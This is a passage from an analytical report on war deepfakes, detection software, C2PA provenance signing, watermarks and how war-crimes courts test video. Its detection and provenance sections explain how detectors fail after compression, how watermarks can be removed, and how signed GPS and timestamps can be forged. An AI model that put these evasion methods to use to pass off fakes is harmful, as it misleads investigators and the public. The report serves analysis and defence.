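In the third experiment, 365 people each watched one of four versions of a video and said whether they thought it had been digitally altered. Of those who saw the untouched recording, 14% said yes and 39% did not know. The share who said yes was 32% for the version with an AI voice, 42% for the one with an AI face and 54% for the one with both. Viewers also rated the video's credibility from 1 to 7. Only the version with both was rated significantly lower than the untouched recording, averaging 5.6 against 6.2.

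The other two experiments involved no AI. In one, with 333 people, the researchers laid a semi-transparent copy of the picture over itself, and average credibility fell from 6.2 to 5.8. In the other, with 355 people, 41% suspected alteration when the sound ran a second late, compared with 10% for the untouched video. Phone footage from a war often has similar faults. In all three experiments, people who suspected alteration tended to find the video less credible, whether or not anyone had altered it.

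### What detection software looks for

Liu and colleagues sort detectors by the evidence they use. Some look for faint patterns that generators leave in the fine detail of a frame when they enlarge a picture or build it up from noise. Some pass each frame through a large general-purpose image model and learn which of its outputs go with generated pictures. Others track movement from one frame to the next. The newest detectors use models that handle both pictures and language to assess what the scene shows, and they often give a written explanation of the result. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, add physiological signs to the list, but these don't help with footage that shows no people, such as a video of a burning ship.

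Compression removes much of this evidence. Each time someone posts a video, the platform compresses it again to save space, discarding fine detail that people hardly notice. The generator's traces are in that detail. Liu and colleagues compared a real frame with a generated one and found stray edges scattered over smooth areas of the generated frame, such as sky and smoke. After 20 rounds of compression, the stray edges were gone and the two frames were nearly indistinguishable in their fine detail.

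Researchers usually score a detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip. A detector with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than guessing. WaveRep, a detector that relies on fine detail, scored 0.93 on clips that had not been through the simulated platforms and close to 0.5 after five rounds of compression.

Filming a screen with a phone probably does similar damage, because the phone adds noise and blur to any remaining traces. The disputed video of the Borhan Street strike in Tehran looked like a recording of a screen, and the experts who examined it disagreed.

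Liang and colleagues tested how well detectors catch fake clips after they spread on social media. To imitate that spread, they compressed the clips, halved their resolution, cut them to eight frames a second and added a made-up news badge. Detectors based on models that handle both pictures and language caught 46% of the fakes on average before these changes and 1.4% after. Adding only the badge to clips that were already compressed cut the detection rate from 30% to 14%.

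Detectors can also fail on new generators, because a detector learns the traces of the models in its training data and a later model may leave different ones. Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors with published AUCs between 0.68 and 0.99 on clips from their nine generators. The detectors' average AUC on each generator fell to between 0.44 and 0.57. In 26 of the 63 pairings of a detector with a generator, the AUC was below 0.5, meaning the detector tended to rate real clips as more likely to be fake than the synthetic ones. Most detectors that did well on an older collection of fake faces also scored lower on *DF26* (2026), a test set made partly with commercial models available in March 2026.

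Much of the apparent skill of a detector called Skyra came from timestamps in its instructions, not from the picture. Two versions were right 72% and 74.5% of the time, weighting real and fake clips equally, on the 633 fakes that had fooled every reviewer and their real originals. Both versions' accuracy fell to 53.7% when the researchers replaced the timestamps with frame numbers.

General chatbots are not a good substitute for detection software, as the Venezuelan minister's use of Gemini suggested. Liang and colleagues tested ten general models, and the strongest, a later Gemini (version 3.1 Pro), was right 63% of the time overall and 54% on clips from Seedance 2.0.

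Detection software can flag real war footage as fake and also miss fakes. Liu and colleagues found that real videos with common camera faults, such as a lens shifting in and out of focus or grain in poor light, set off many more false alarms. For the detector D3, which follows movement, the false-alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher on these videos than on ordinary real ones. Detectors that assess the content of a scene missed more fakes when the clips showed war, crime, disasters or security-camera footage, probably because real footage of such events is also chaotic and poor in quality.

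### Laboratory clips and clips found online

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested open-source detectors on online material and on the academic test sets for which the developers had reported results. The online material consisted of 45 hours of video, along with audio and images, that users of social media or of a free checking service had flagged as possibly AI-manipulated in 2024. The video detectors' AUC was 50% lower on this material than on the academic test sets. Commercial products did better than the open-source detectors but did not match trained analysts. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), none of the commercial products reached 90% accuracy.

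The comparison is somewhat unfair to the software. People often submitted clips because they could not judge them themselves, so the collection is probably harder to judge than typical social media videos. It also provides little evidence about videos of strikes and explosions, because the researchers removed every video without a realistic human face.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Fit for Purpose?*, using 173 political videos that circulated online between 2018 and September 2025. The best detector from a university or government reached an AUC of 0.74. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, though all struggled with video. Part of the reason was that platforms had heavily compressed the real videos, which looked quite unlike the clean real footage in laboratory datasets. A detector trained only on clean footage can mistake signs of compression for signs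 of forgery.

### Why a good detector can flag mostly real clips

Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time on both fake and real clips, and an investigator runs it on 1,000 clips from a war, 50 of which are fake. It will flag 45 of the fakes and 95 of the 950 real clips, so only 32% of the 140 flagged clips are fake.

The result depends on how common fakes are. If 500 of the 1,000 clips were fake, the same detector would flag 450 fakes and 50 real clips, and 90% of its alarms would be correct. A company that tests its product on equal numbers of real and fake clips can truthfully advertise that figure, but most of the alarms will be false in a newsroom where fewer than one in ten clips is fake.

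The same sum works for rates that researchers have measured, if those rates hold for this mix of clips:

| Who or what judges | Fakes flagged, of 50 | Real clips flagged, of 950 | Flagged clips that are fake | Unflagged clips that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined detector, right 90% of the time | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |
| Reviewers in Liang and colleagues' test | 30 | 217 | 12% | 2.6% |
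| D3, at its normal setting | 37 | 417 | 8% | 2.4% |
| WaveRep, set to a 1% false-alarm rate | 7 | 10 | 43% | 4.4% |

The last two rows use Liu and colleagues' figures for clips that had already been through simulated reposting. WaveRep caught 14% of the fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best result among 18 detectors. An alarm from WaveRep is stronger evidence of a fake than one from the imagined detector, because WaveRep so rarely flags a real clip. A clip that it passes is only slightly less likely to be fake than before the test, at 4.4% against 5%.

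During a crisis, a team that uses D3 must check 454 flagged clips by hand to find 37 fakes, and it still misses 13. Publishing the flags unchecked would be worse, because each real clip of an attack wrongly flagged as fake gives the attacker a reason to deny it that looks technical. A very strict detector can help pick out a few clips to check first, as long as nobody treats the rest as verified.

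### The NATO planners

In late 2025 two NATO bodies, Allied Command Transformation and the Communications and Information Agency, ran an exercise on how AI content affects military decisions. *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* describes the exercise. Rauschenbach, who wrote it, heads the public-sector business of Reality Defender, the detection company that made the fakes for the exercise.

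The participants were experienced planners at the operational level, between unit tactics and national strategy. They received trusted analysis and detailed, verified reports that no threat was imminent, along with misleading AI analysis and deepfakes, including a fabricated news video. According to Rauschenbach, they "repeatedly ignored accurate reporting in favor of a single fabricated video" and ordered military action on a fictional region. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*, a trade-press report based on the company's post, names the region as Valkenvania.

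NATO's own writing does not confirm or contradict this. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Scaling Innovation Across the Alliance* (2026) reviews the Innovation Continuum, the programme that included the exercise. It describes three NATO projects and a Turkish initiative but does not mention the deepfake test. The omission is weak evidence, because the article gives only a few examples and lists cognitive warfare among the programme's priorities for 2026.

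Rauschenbach does not say how many planners took part, how many favoured action, what they ordered or how long they had. Most seriously, Rauschenbach reports no comparison group of planners who received the same reports without the video, so nobody can tell how many would have ordered action anyway. People in an exercise expect something to happen, and they may treat a dramatic news report as the organisers' signal that the scenario has moved on. The planners may also have had no way to telephone a unit in the region, whereas Trump said he telephoned a general about the carrier.

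The claim that the experiment "proved" that skilled soldiers are vulnerable is therefore too strong. Some planners plausibly gave a vivid video more weight than a dry report, and one exercise is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often or whether the AI mattered. A recycled clip or an actor reading false news might have worked just as well.

The company's story also does not support its remedy, automatic detection at every level of command. The planners already had verified reports that contradicted the video. If they ignored those, they might have ignored a software warning too, and a detector that wrongly judged the video authentic would have made it more persuasive. Gazis and colleagues recommend that armed forces combine forensic review with checks on a file's origin and verification by the command itself. Verification by the command fits the exercise best, because Rauschenbach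 describes the planners' mistake as acting before they had resolved a contradiction.

### Measuring the effect on support for retaliation

The viewer studies measured recognition, credibility and willingness to share. None of them covered the use of force, so they don't show whether a fake makes people want to retaliate. Xue and colleagues come closest to measuring behaviour. They found that people who were overconfident in their judgements were more willing to share clips they took to be real. This finding is a correlation, and the clips showed scenes such as cooking and wildlife.

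A direct test would randomly assign people to one of three versions of the same crisis. One group would read a report of an attack, another would read the report and see a synthetic video of the attack, and a third would get both and then learn that the video was fake. Everyone would say whether they supported retaliation. The difference in support between the first two groups would measure the video's effect. Comparing the third group with the first would show whether a correction fully undoes that effect, which matters because fact-checks usually arrive after the video has spread.

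A war game could use the same design with teams of officers, but it would need many more officers than exercises normally have. Suppose 20% of teams order a strike without the video and 50% with it. The organisers would need about 40 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference at the usual 5% significance level. With five members per team, the two groups would need about 400 officers.

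## Signed recordings and marked AI output: what provenance standards prove

Provenance systems record a file's origin when it is made, whereas detection software looks for signs of forgery in a file of unknown origin. A camera can sign a genuine recording, and an AI generator can put a hidden mark in its output. A signature or mark gives an investigator something firmer to check than the look of the picture, but in war it usually doesn't survive until the investigator sees the file.

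### How a camera signs a recording

The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The group calls its signed records Content Credentials.

The camera first calculates a hash, a short number that depends on every part of the recording. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the number has 256 binary digits, and changing a single pixel changes the hash completely. In practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash.

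The camera then adds statements about the recording, called assertions. In an example from C2PA's specification, a photograph carries details of the camera, its GPS position, a thumbnail and the hash. The camera lists these assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can use that key to make a new signature. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which the camera embeds in the file.

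The viewer's software, called a validator, recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest and checks the signature. To establish whose key made the signature, it uses a certificate from an authority that vouches for the key's holder. C2PA keeps a trust list of approved authorities. Because certificates expire, the camera can also obtain a timestamp from a trusted service to show that it signed while the certificate was valid. C2PA (2025) keeps a second trust list for these services.

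If someone edits the picture without signing it again, the hashes no longer match and the validator reports the change. But anyone can delete the whole manifest, and the file then looks like the many files that never had one.

### One clip from the phone to the public

Suppose a shopkeeper uses an app that signs video to film a missile hitting a fuel depot. The file on her phone has a complete provenance record. She wants to cut the first ten seconds because they show her brother's face.

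When someone shortens a signed video in a program that supports C2PA, the program records the cut, signs the shorter clip and lists the original as an "ingredient". Viewers can see that someone shortened the clip, but the new file doesn't contain the original, so they can't recheck its hash. They have to trust the editing program, which checked the original once and recorded the result. A program without C2PA support may break the match between the video and its signed hash, or drop the manifest. C2PA's explainer describes a third possibility, in which someone crops a picture in a program without support and then opens it in one that has it. The second program's signer then implicitly vouches for a crop that nobody recorded.

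The shopkeeper sends the clip to a cousin abroad through a messaging app. These apps usually compress video by re-encoding it, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists re-encoding, screenshots and most uploads among the things that strip Content Credentials. Sending the clip as a document attachment would normally preserve the original file, but few people in a hurry do that.

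The cousin then posts the clip on a social media platform, which compresses it again. The best recent evidence on what platforms do with provenance data comes from AI-generated files. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, used ten generators to make 17 pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the files on four platforms and checked after 24 hours whether each platform had labelled them as AI:

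| Platform | Uploads | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| All four | 59 | 36 (61%) |

Fifteen of the 17 files carried a machine-readable sign of their origin, so the platforms missed many signs they could have read. They labeled every upload made with Google's Gemini but only one of the seven made with Kling. Kling's files had ordinary metadata and a visible watermark but no Content Credentials.

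The researchers then downloaded their posts and found that the platforms had removed most of the provenance data. The main exceptions were signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could detect. Only TikTok consistently added a signed record of its own label to the downloaded file. None of the test files had been signed by a camera, but camera credentials use the same kind of manifest, so platforms would probably remove them too.

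Labelling was worse for posts already in circulation. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the posts that the researchers judged to be deepfakes about subjects such as war, floods and elections. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Many had probably lost their provenance data before upload, though some may never have had any.

By evening, the shopkeeper's clip may have a million views and no provenance data, while the signed original is still on her phone. An investigator who reaches her can check the original and compare the viral copy with it frame by frame. That could save hours of authentication, but investigators still have to find her, as they did before cameras could sign recordings.

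C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the manifest online and hide a watermark in the picture that links to that copy. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, recommends this combination because the watermark can survive when the manifest does not. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in its success. The remedy works only if someone maintains the online store and the platform looks for the watermark.

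### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the signed parts of the file have not changed since signing, and that someone signed them with a key certified by an approved authority. It does not prove that the scene was real. If a forger points a signing camera at a monitor showing a synthetic air strike, the camera produces a correctly signed recording of a monitor. The disputed Borhan Street video from Tehran looked like a recording of a screen, and a signature on it would not have shown whether the footage on the screen was real.

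A signature also doesn't show who fired. Al Jazeera's live footage from Gaza was genuine, but analysts still misread the light in it. A signature on the Mehr clip from Minab would not have shown which building the missile hit or who launched it. A signed, complete editing history could have helped with the annotated video that Iran's foreign ministry released, by showing what Iranian officials had changed.

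Location and time matter most for recycled footage, and they are the easiest parts of a signed recording to falsify. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the GPS position in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, and a validator displayed the false position without a warning. Google had left the position outside the signature's protection so that users could remove it for privacy. A forger could do the same to make a real, signed photograph of a crater appear to come from another country, so investigators still have to match the picture to a map.

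The researchers also replaced the date on a signed picture. The timestamp covers the signature, but the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. An honest timestamp service certifies only the present time, so the easiest forgery is to make an old recording look new, which is what people who recycle war footage want.

These gaps are partly design choices, and engineers can close them. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of the rest. They also found a picture from an Arizona election office's pilot project that passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had altered it. An expired certificate seems to be at least part of the reason. Such failures could be a problem for war-crimes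 investigators, who may need a file to remain checkable for ten years or more.

### The Nikon flaw

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released a software update that let its Z6III camera sign pictures under the C2PA standard. It offered the service mainly to media organisations and others whose work has to be trustworthy. Eight days later Nikon confirmed a flaw found by the photographer Adam Horshack. The camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, could put a valid signature on a picture from another source.

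Horshack first obtained a signature for a photograph taken on a camera without the signing feature. He then used AI to make a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw file format and inserted that data into a file from another Z6III. His signing camera certified the result. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that this was an exact digital copy of the AI picture, so nobody could have caught it by looking for traces of a photographed screen.

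Nikon suspended the service and told users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Photographers who had taken genuine pictures with the feature also lost their proof of origin. The withdrawal did not fully work, because a camera could keep signing pictures if its owner did not reconnect it to Nikon's cloud service, and validators did not check by default whether Nikon had revoked a certificate.

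Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. When they examined one of Horshack's signed AI pictures months later, Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid and another validator reported it as invalid. Neither showed the revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues blame the C2PA standard, which makes checking for revocation optional.

Horshack published his discovery, but an intelligence service that found a similar flaw would have strong reason to keep it secret until it needed one convincing picture. Because signatures are rare and people trust them, a fake with a valid one could do more damage than an unsigned fake. Golaszewski and colleagues concluded that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence or journalism. Less than three weeks later, Canon (2026) announced a C2PA system for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

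### Phones and cameras that sign

Leica sold the first consumer camera with C2PA signing, the M11-P, in October 2023. Support has since reached phones:

| Device | Signing available from | What the maker offers |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 | 2025 | Signs every JPEG photo automatically |
| Nikon Z6III | August 2025 | Suspended in September 2025 |
| Canon EOS R1 and R5 Mark II | May 2026 | Signing for news organisations |
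| iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | September 2026 | Apple's own system, for photos in a special mode |

These features were designed around photographs, but people usually record strikes on video. The C2PA standard covers video, and in 2025 Sony announced a professional camcorder that signs its footage, but bystanders are unlikely to carry one.

Apple's new camera mode uses the company's own design instead of C2PA. According to the design that Apple (2026) published in September, the image sensor signs the raw data as soon as it captures a picture, before the phone's main software can alter it. Apple's servers later turn the data into a viewable picture and sign that. While it is online, the phone collects a timestamp every 15 minutes on average, and it requests another after it takes the picture. Apple guarantees that the photographer took the picture between the two timestamps.

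An internet shutdown would weaken that guarantee. If someone had used this feature during a ten-day shutdown like those Iran imposes, the earlier timestamp could date from before the shutdown and the later one from after it, leaving a gap of at least ten days. By comparison, Bellingcat used shadows alone to date the Minab videos to within an hour. Google's phone has a secure internal clock and can issue its own timestamps offline (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*). But the clock runs only while the phone is switched on, so a flat battery during a power cut could stop it.

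Gregory (2026), who works at WITNESS and received a briefing from Apple before the launch, calls Apple's approach the most reliable yet for showing that a photo reflects reality in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* Gregory also notes that Apple does not specify in its technical paper whether its fraud checks cover photographs of screens. Developers raised the same objection, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

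Few people in a war zone will have the feature. The cheapest iPhone 18 Pro costs $1,199, and users have to switch the mode on before taking a picture. At launch, Apple did not offer the feature in China, and iPhone 18 Pro users in the EU could view the signed pictures but not take them.

### Hidden marks in AI output

AI generators can also add a watermark to their output. Google's SynthID, for example, is a pattern of small changes to the picture that people cannot see. One program adds the pattern as the generator produces the picture, and a matching program checks for it later. OpenAI also uses SynthID for its images, according to Gizmodo.

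A watermark is part of the picture, so it survives many changes that destroy a manifest. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists the image version of SynthID as more than 99% robust to common edits in its comparison of marking methods. Rijsbosch and colleagues could still detect such marks after platforms had processed the files. Fact-checkers have found SynthID in war fakes, including the fake video of the damaged Kerch bridge.

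A determined forger can remove the mark. Researchers have removed invisible watermarks by adding noise to a picture and having another AI model redraw it. No watermark is secure against an attacker with full access to the model and the marking method. A public detector can also help a forger, who can keep changing a picture until the detector no longer finds the mark. Young and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards, such as using several watermarks, before a company makes its detector public.

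The simplest way to avoid the mark is to choose a generator that doesn't add one. People who run a model from its published weights can usually switch off or delete the part that adds a watermark. A government that wants unmarked footage could do this with a video model such as MAGI-2 once Sand.ai publishes the weights.

Finding a watermark is strong evidence that AI made or altered a clip, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the clip is real. Suppose half of all fakes carry a watermark that is still detectable, and a clip has a 20% chance of being fake. If a perfect detector finds no watermark, the chance falls to about 11%. It would fall less if the suspected forgers wanted to deceive a government, because they are the most likely to avoid watermarks.

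Someone can also put an AI mark on a real recording. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" attacks for attempts to make genuine material look synthetic or synthetic material look genuine. A government trying to discredit a video of its own air strike could run the footage through a commercial AI editing tool, post the marked copy and invite people to test it. Innocent editing can have a similar effect. Apple plans to add SynthID to most images edited with its AI tools, so a genuine photograph of a bombed street could carry an AI mark because somebody removed a lamp post. The mark shows that AI software processed the picture, but an investigator still has to find out what it changed.

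### Why a missing signature means little

No reliable count exists of how much war footage carries Content Credentials, but the share must be tiny because few cameras sign video and most uploads remove the data. C2PA's explainer gives "Maybe" as the answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials, and says the standard should not create a class of less trusted material.

The arithmetic supports that caution. Suppose again that a clip has a 20% chance of being fake, that 2% of genuine clips reach investigators with their credentials intact, and that no fakes have valid credentials. A missing credential then raises the chance of a fake from 20% to 20.3%. If 90% of genuine clips arrived with credentials, a missing one would raise it to 71%. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) also argues, without giving numbers, that suspicion of unsigned files makes sense only if people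 sign nearly everything and platforms everywhere preserve the credentials.

A valid signature can be very informative even when signatures are rare. Suppose a clip has a 20% chance of being fake before its signature is checked. If 2% of genuine clips and 0.01% of fakes carry valid signatures, finding one lowers that chance to about 0.1%. If forgers learn to film screens or exploit faulty cameras, and 0.5% of fakes carry valid signatures, the chance falls only to about 6%. These rates are illustrative, but they show that the value of a signature depends mostly on how many forgers obtain one.

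A single institution could sign everything it publishes, so that a missing signature would be a reason to doubt any recording attributed to it. If Pakistan's military had signed every briefing it published, an editor could have looked for a signed copy of the spokesman's supposed admission and found none. The editor could have learned the same from a telephone call, but a signed archive would have been available at any hour.

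When some AI content is labelled, people tend to assume that unlabelled content is real. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) summarises an experiment in which labels on AI images made participants more willing to believe false claims shown with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims shown with labelled AI images. When platforms label a third of the deepfakes about wars and elections, the other two-thirds may seem more credible.

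### Apps built for evidence

Long before generative AI, human rights groups wanted cameras that sign their recordings. WITNESS and the Guardian Project, which develops security software for activists, began building a capture app about fifteen years ago, after people repeatedly claimed that real footage from places such as Syria was fake. The app became ProofMode, which handles photos and video. According to Gregory, WITNESS approached the large technology companies, including Apple in 2016 or 2017, but was too early.

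The International Bar Association, a lawyers' organisation based in London, launched a stricter app, eyeWitness to Atrocities, in 2015. Users must record with the app's own camera and cannot import existing video. The app stores the time, the GPS position and the identities of nearby mobile masts and Wi-Fi networks, which help to check the position. It hashes and encrypts the recording and stores it outside the phone's ordinary gallery. The user can then send it to a secure server, where the organisation's lawyers review it and prepare it for investigators.

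The original goes straight from the phone to an archive that documents who has handled it, so it skips the stages at which the shopkeeper's clip lost its record. The user can still post a copy elsewhere. The app can also delete its contents quickly if the user is in danger.

In 2018 a military court in Bukavu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, used photographs from the app in the trial of two militia commanders accused of crimes against humanity over attacks on villages in 2012. The court sentenced both to life in prison. The photographs showed mass graves and survivors' injuries, but the app did not exist in 2012, so they could record only what remained years later. Survivors' testimony had to connect the graves and injuries to the attackers.

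The app worked because lawyers knew what they needed to prove and had trained people to use it. Someone who happens to see a missile strike rarely has such an app open, so the first videos of most attacks will come from ordinary cameras. Such apps will be more useful for later documenting damage, graves and wounds.

### Danger to the person filming

Metadata that helps an investigator can also help a secret police force, because a file with an exact position, time and device can lead to the person who made it. Families in Minab already feared punishment for talking to outsiders. Removing the metadata does not fully protect the person filming, since Bellingcat used the buildings in one Minab video to work out where it was filmed. But metadata may narrow the location from a street to a precise address.

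The core C2PA standard does not require a person's name, though an optional extension lets people add one. Even without a name, a signature can identify the photographer. If a phone signs every picture with the same key, an investigator can link an anonymous picture of a massacre to a holiday photograph the owner posted under a real name. Google's phones avoid this by using a new key and certificate for each picture. On iPhones, every finished picture has the same Apple signature. Apple says it can revoke a fraudulent picture without exposing the photographer. According to InfoQ, developers who discussed the design pointed out that this anonymity depends on Apple's servers.

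Neither design protects someone whose phone a soldier seizes at a checkpoint. Apple's signed raw file stays on the phone until the owner develops it, and then remains among the deleted photos for 30 days. Having a capture app installed is itself suspicious. C2PA describes a safer sequence, in which a human rights defender sends signed footage to an organisation that removes the identifying details before publishing it. That works if the defender can send the file before anyone searches the phone.

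Anonymity also makes the evidence less useful. Apple designed its system so that outsiders cannot tell whether two pictures came from the same iPhone. An investigator with ten signed photographs of an explosion cannot tell from the signatures whether they come from ten witnesses or one. The investigator would have to compare the camera positions or find the photographers.

### The rules in force

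Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks in their output. People and organisations that use AI to create a deepfake must visibly disclose that it is artificial. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes objects, places and events as well as people, so it covers a synthetic video of a burning port.

Rijsbosch and colleagues report that both duties generally apply from 2 August 2026, with a four-month grace period for systems already on the market. That period ended on 2 December 2026. In July the European Commission published guidelines on what counts as a deepfake.

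The Act has large gaps for war footage. It exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, which may cover many of those who post fakes. It also does not apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to comply even if it did.

The EU's Digital Services Act mentions prominent deepfake labels as one way large platforms can reduce risks to society, but does not directly require them. X relies partly on provenance data to enforce its penalty for undisclosed AI war videos. California requires covered providers to embed hidden disclosures in AI-generated media, and China also has marking rules.

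In January 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its Australian, Canadian and British partners published non-binding guidance on signing genuine recordings. They encouraged organisations to prepare for Content Credentials and preserve provenance data. They favoured durable credentials, which combine a signed manifest with a watermark and a way to recognise copies of the same picture, but warned that credentials would not solve the problem alone.

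Fifteen months later, Golaszewski and colleagues, one of whom works at the NSA, advised against relying on the standard for high-stakes uses. The two positions are compatible, because an organisation can start signing its own recordings now while a commander refuses to treat a valid signature on somebody else's recording as proof of an attack.

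## War-crimes trials: how judges test video

The videos in recent major war-crimes judgments predate Content Credentials, so the judges had no signatures to check. The International Criminal Court (ICC) also has no fixed test for whether a digital file is genuine. Its judges weigh a video together with the other evidence, often more than ten years after it was filmed.

### The ICC's rules of evidence

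Judges at international criminal courts consider whether a piece of evidence is relevant, how much it helps to prove a fact (its probative value), and whether using it would make the trial unfair (prejudice). *Closing cases with open-source* (White, 2023) explains that a video's probative value depends largely on whether it is authentic and reliable. The ICC's statute does not prescribe how to prove either. Judges can use a video without a chain of custody, and they can rely on one without corroboration.

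ICC chambers now usually let both sides submit all their evidence, and the judges assess it only when they write the judgment. This saves time during the trial, but the parties may not learn until the end which videos the judges believed, or why. Judges must consider every item but need not discuss each one.

Rulings on individual items gave lawyers more guidance. The *Videos* chapter of the Leiden Guidelines, written by lawyers from Leiden University, collects several of them. At the trial of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia leader, judges refused to admit a video because the prosecution knew when it was broadcast but not when it was filmed. At the trial of Thomas Lubanga, another Congolese militia leader, judges relied on footage of child soldiers only where the children were clearly under 15, and drew no conclusion from footage that showed children for two seconds.

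The proof that judges need rises as a case goes on:

| Stage | What the judges must find |
|---|---|
| Arrest warrant | Reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime |
| Confirmation of charges | Substantial grounds to believe it |
| Conviction | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt |

One doubtful clip does not free a defendant if other evidence proves the same fact. Doubt about a clip matters more when the prosecution asks judges to infer something from it. In slides for its ICC summer school, the University of Galway (2026) quotes the appeal judges' rule that such an inference must be "the only reasonable conclusion". A video of a commander standing beside bodies might justify a warrant but would not by itself justify a murder conviction, because the commander could have arrived after the killing.

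### Al-Werfalli: videos that no trial tested

On 15 August 2017 ICC judges issued a warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a commander in eastern Libya, over the killing of 33 people in seven incidents. The warrant drew extensively on videos posted online that appeared to show him taking part in executions (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, *New evidence, new challenges*, 2026). The last incident took place about four weeks before the warrant, so an international court can act on video fairly quickly when it needs only reasonable grounds.

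Al-Werfalli died in 2021 without appearing before the ICC, so no defence lawyer ever asked who had filmed the executions, whether the clips were complete, or who had given the orders. The court had also used video against Ahmad al-Mahdi, who destroyed shrines in Timbuktu, but he pleaded guilty in 2016 and did not contest the footage. As late as 2023, *Expert Evidence and Digital Open Source Information* (Gillett and Fan) found very few cases, if any, in which the court had relied on open-source material for a critical finding.

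### Al Hassan: a disputed video with four supports

The International Criminal Court gave its first detailed answer to a challenge to the authenticity of video evidence in a case from Mali. Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz worked for the Islamic police in Timbuktu while armed groups controlled the city in 2012 and early 2013. The court convicted him on 26 June 2024 (International Criminal Court, 2024). His lawyers had disputed the authenticity and integrity of some of the videos, which nobody had formally authenticated.

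The judges explained in a footnote why they relied on the videos anyway. A witness had recognised where some of them were filmed, and a geolocation expert had identified the same likely places. Another expert had used metadata to work out when the files were last modified. Other, authenticated videos showed similar scenes.

This was a sensible way to test footage from 2012, when the most likely frauds were an old clip with a new caption or a staged scene. The same four pieces of evidence would prove less about a clip from 2026. A fake can match the map, as the Evin clip did. A modification date does not show when a camera recorded the scene, and a forger could copy the look of authenticated videos.

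Two identifications of the same place are independent only if the second person had not seen the first person's answer. In April 2021, a lawyer in Al Hassan's trial questioned an image-analysis expert about cognitive bias. The expert agreed that seeing someone else's geolocation before doing one's own could create such bias, according to the trial transcript (International Criminal Court, 2021).

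SITU, a New York research and design practice, built a virtual model of Timbuktu for the case to show the court where each video and photograph belonged. A model like this can expose contradictions between clips that look convincing on their own, but it can't identify a person who isn't in the footage. One ICC judge told McDermott and colleagues that a film might clearly show a flogging in Timbuktu's market without showing who carried it out.

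### The Facebook rulings of 2025

On 24 July 2025 the ICC convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona of crimes in the Central African Republic between 2012 and 2014. The judges had about 943 items of Facebook evidence, including private messages and screenshots of posts. The defence wanted them to presume all of it unreliable because Facebook users can post falsehoods (Irving and Rewald, 2025, *Digital Evidence Before the ICC*). The judges refused and said they would assess each item separately. They also dismissed "mere submissions" of tampering as speculative.

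But the judges gave the messages little weight unless a writer, a recipient or someone else who knew about them could explain them. Even data from Facebook itself, such as the internet address a person had used, did not prove who wrote a post or where the writer was, so an authentic message can prove very little about a defendant.

In October 2025 another chamber convicted Ali Abd-Al-Rahman of crimes in Darfur. It declined to rely on a Facebook expert because lawyers had questioned the expert about material they had not properly introduced. Both rulings concerned Facebook evidence, so it is unclear how the ICC would treat an anonymous clip of an air strike.

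### MH17: a missile launcher on film

A Dutch national court carried out the most thorough judicial test of war video in the trial over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. A missile brought down the plane over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Dutch prosecutors charged three Russians and a Ukrainian who held posts among the separatists fighting there. None of them came to court, and only Oleg Pulatov sent lawyers. The trial began in March 2020 and lasted 32 months, partly because the defence asked for further investigation of other explanations, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group.

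The prosecution said that the missile came from a Buk launcher, a tracked vehicle that carries four missiles and its own radar. Photographs and videos showed one moving through separatist territory on the day of the crash. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) sets out the sequence:

| Place | What the images show |
|---|---|
| Donetsk | The launcher on a trailer behind a white Volvo lorry |
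| Makiivka | The same trailer; four missiles on the launcher |
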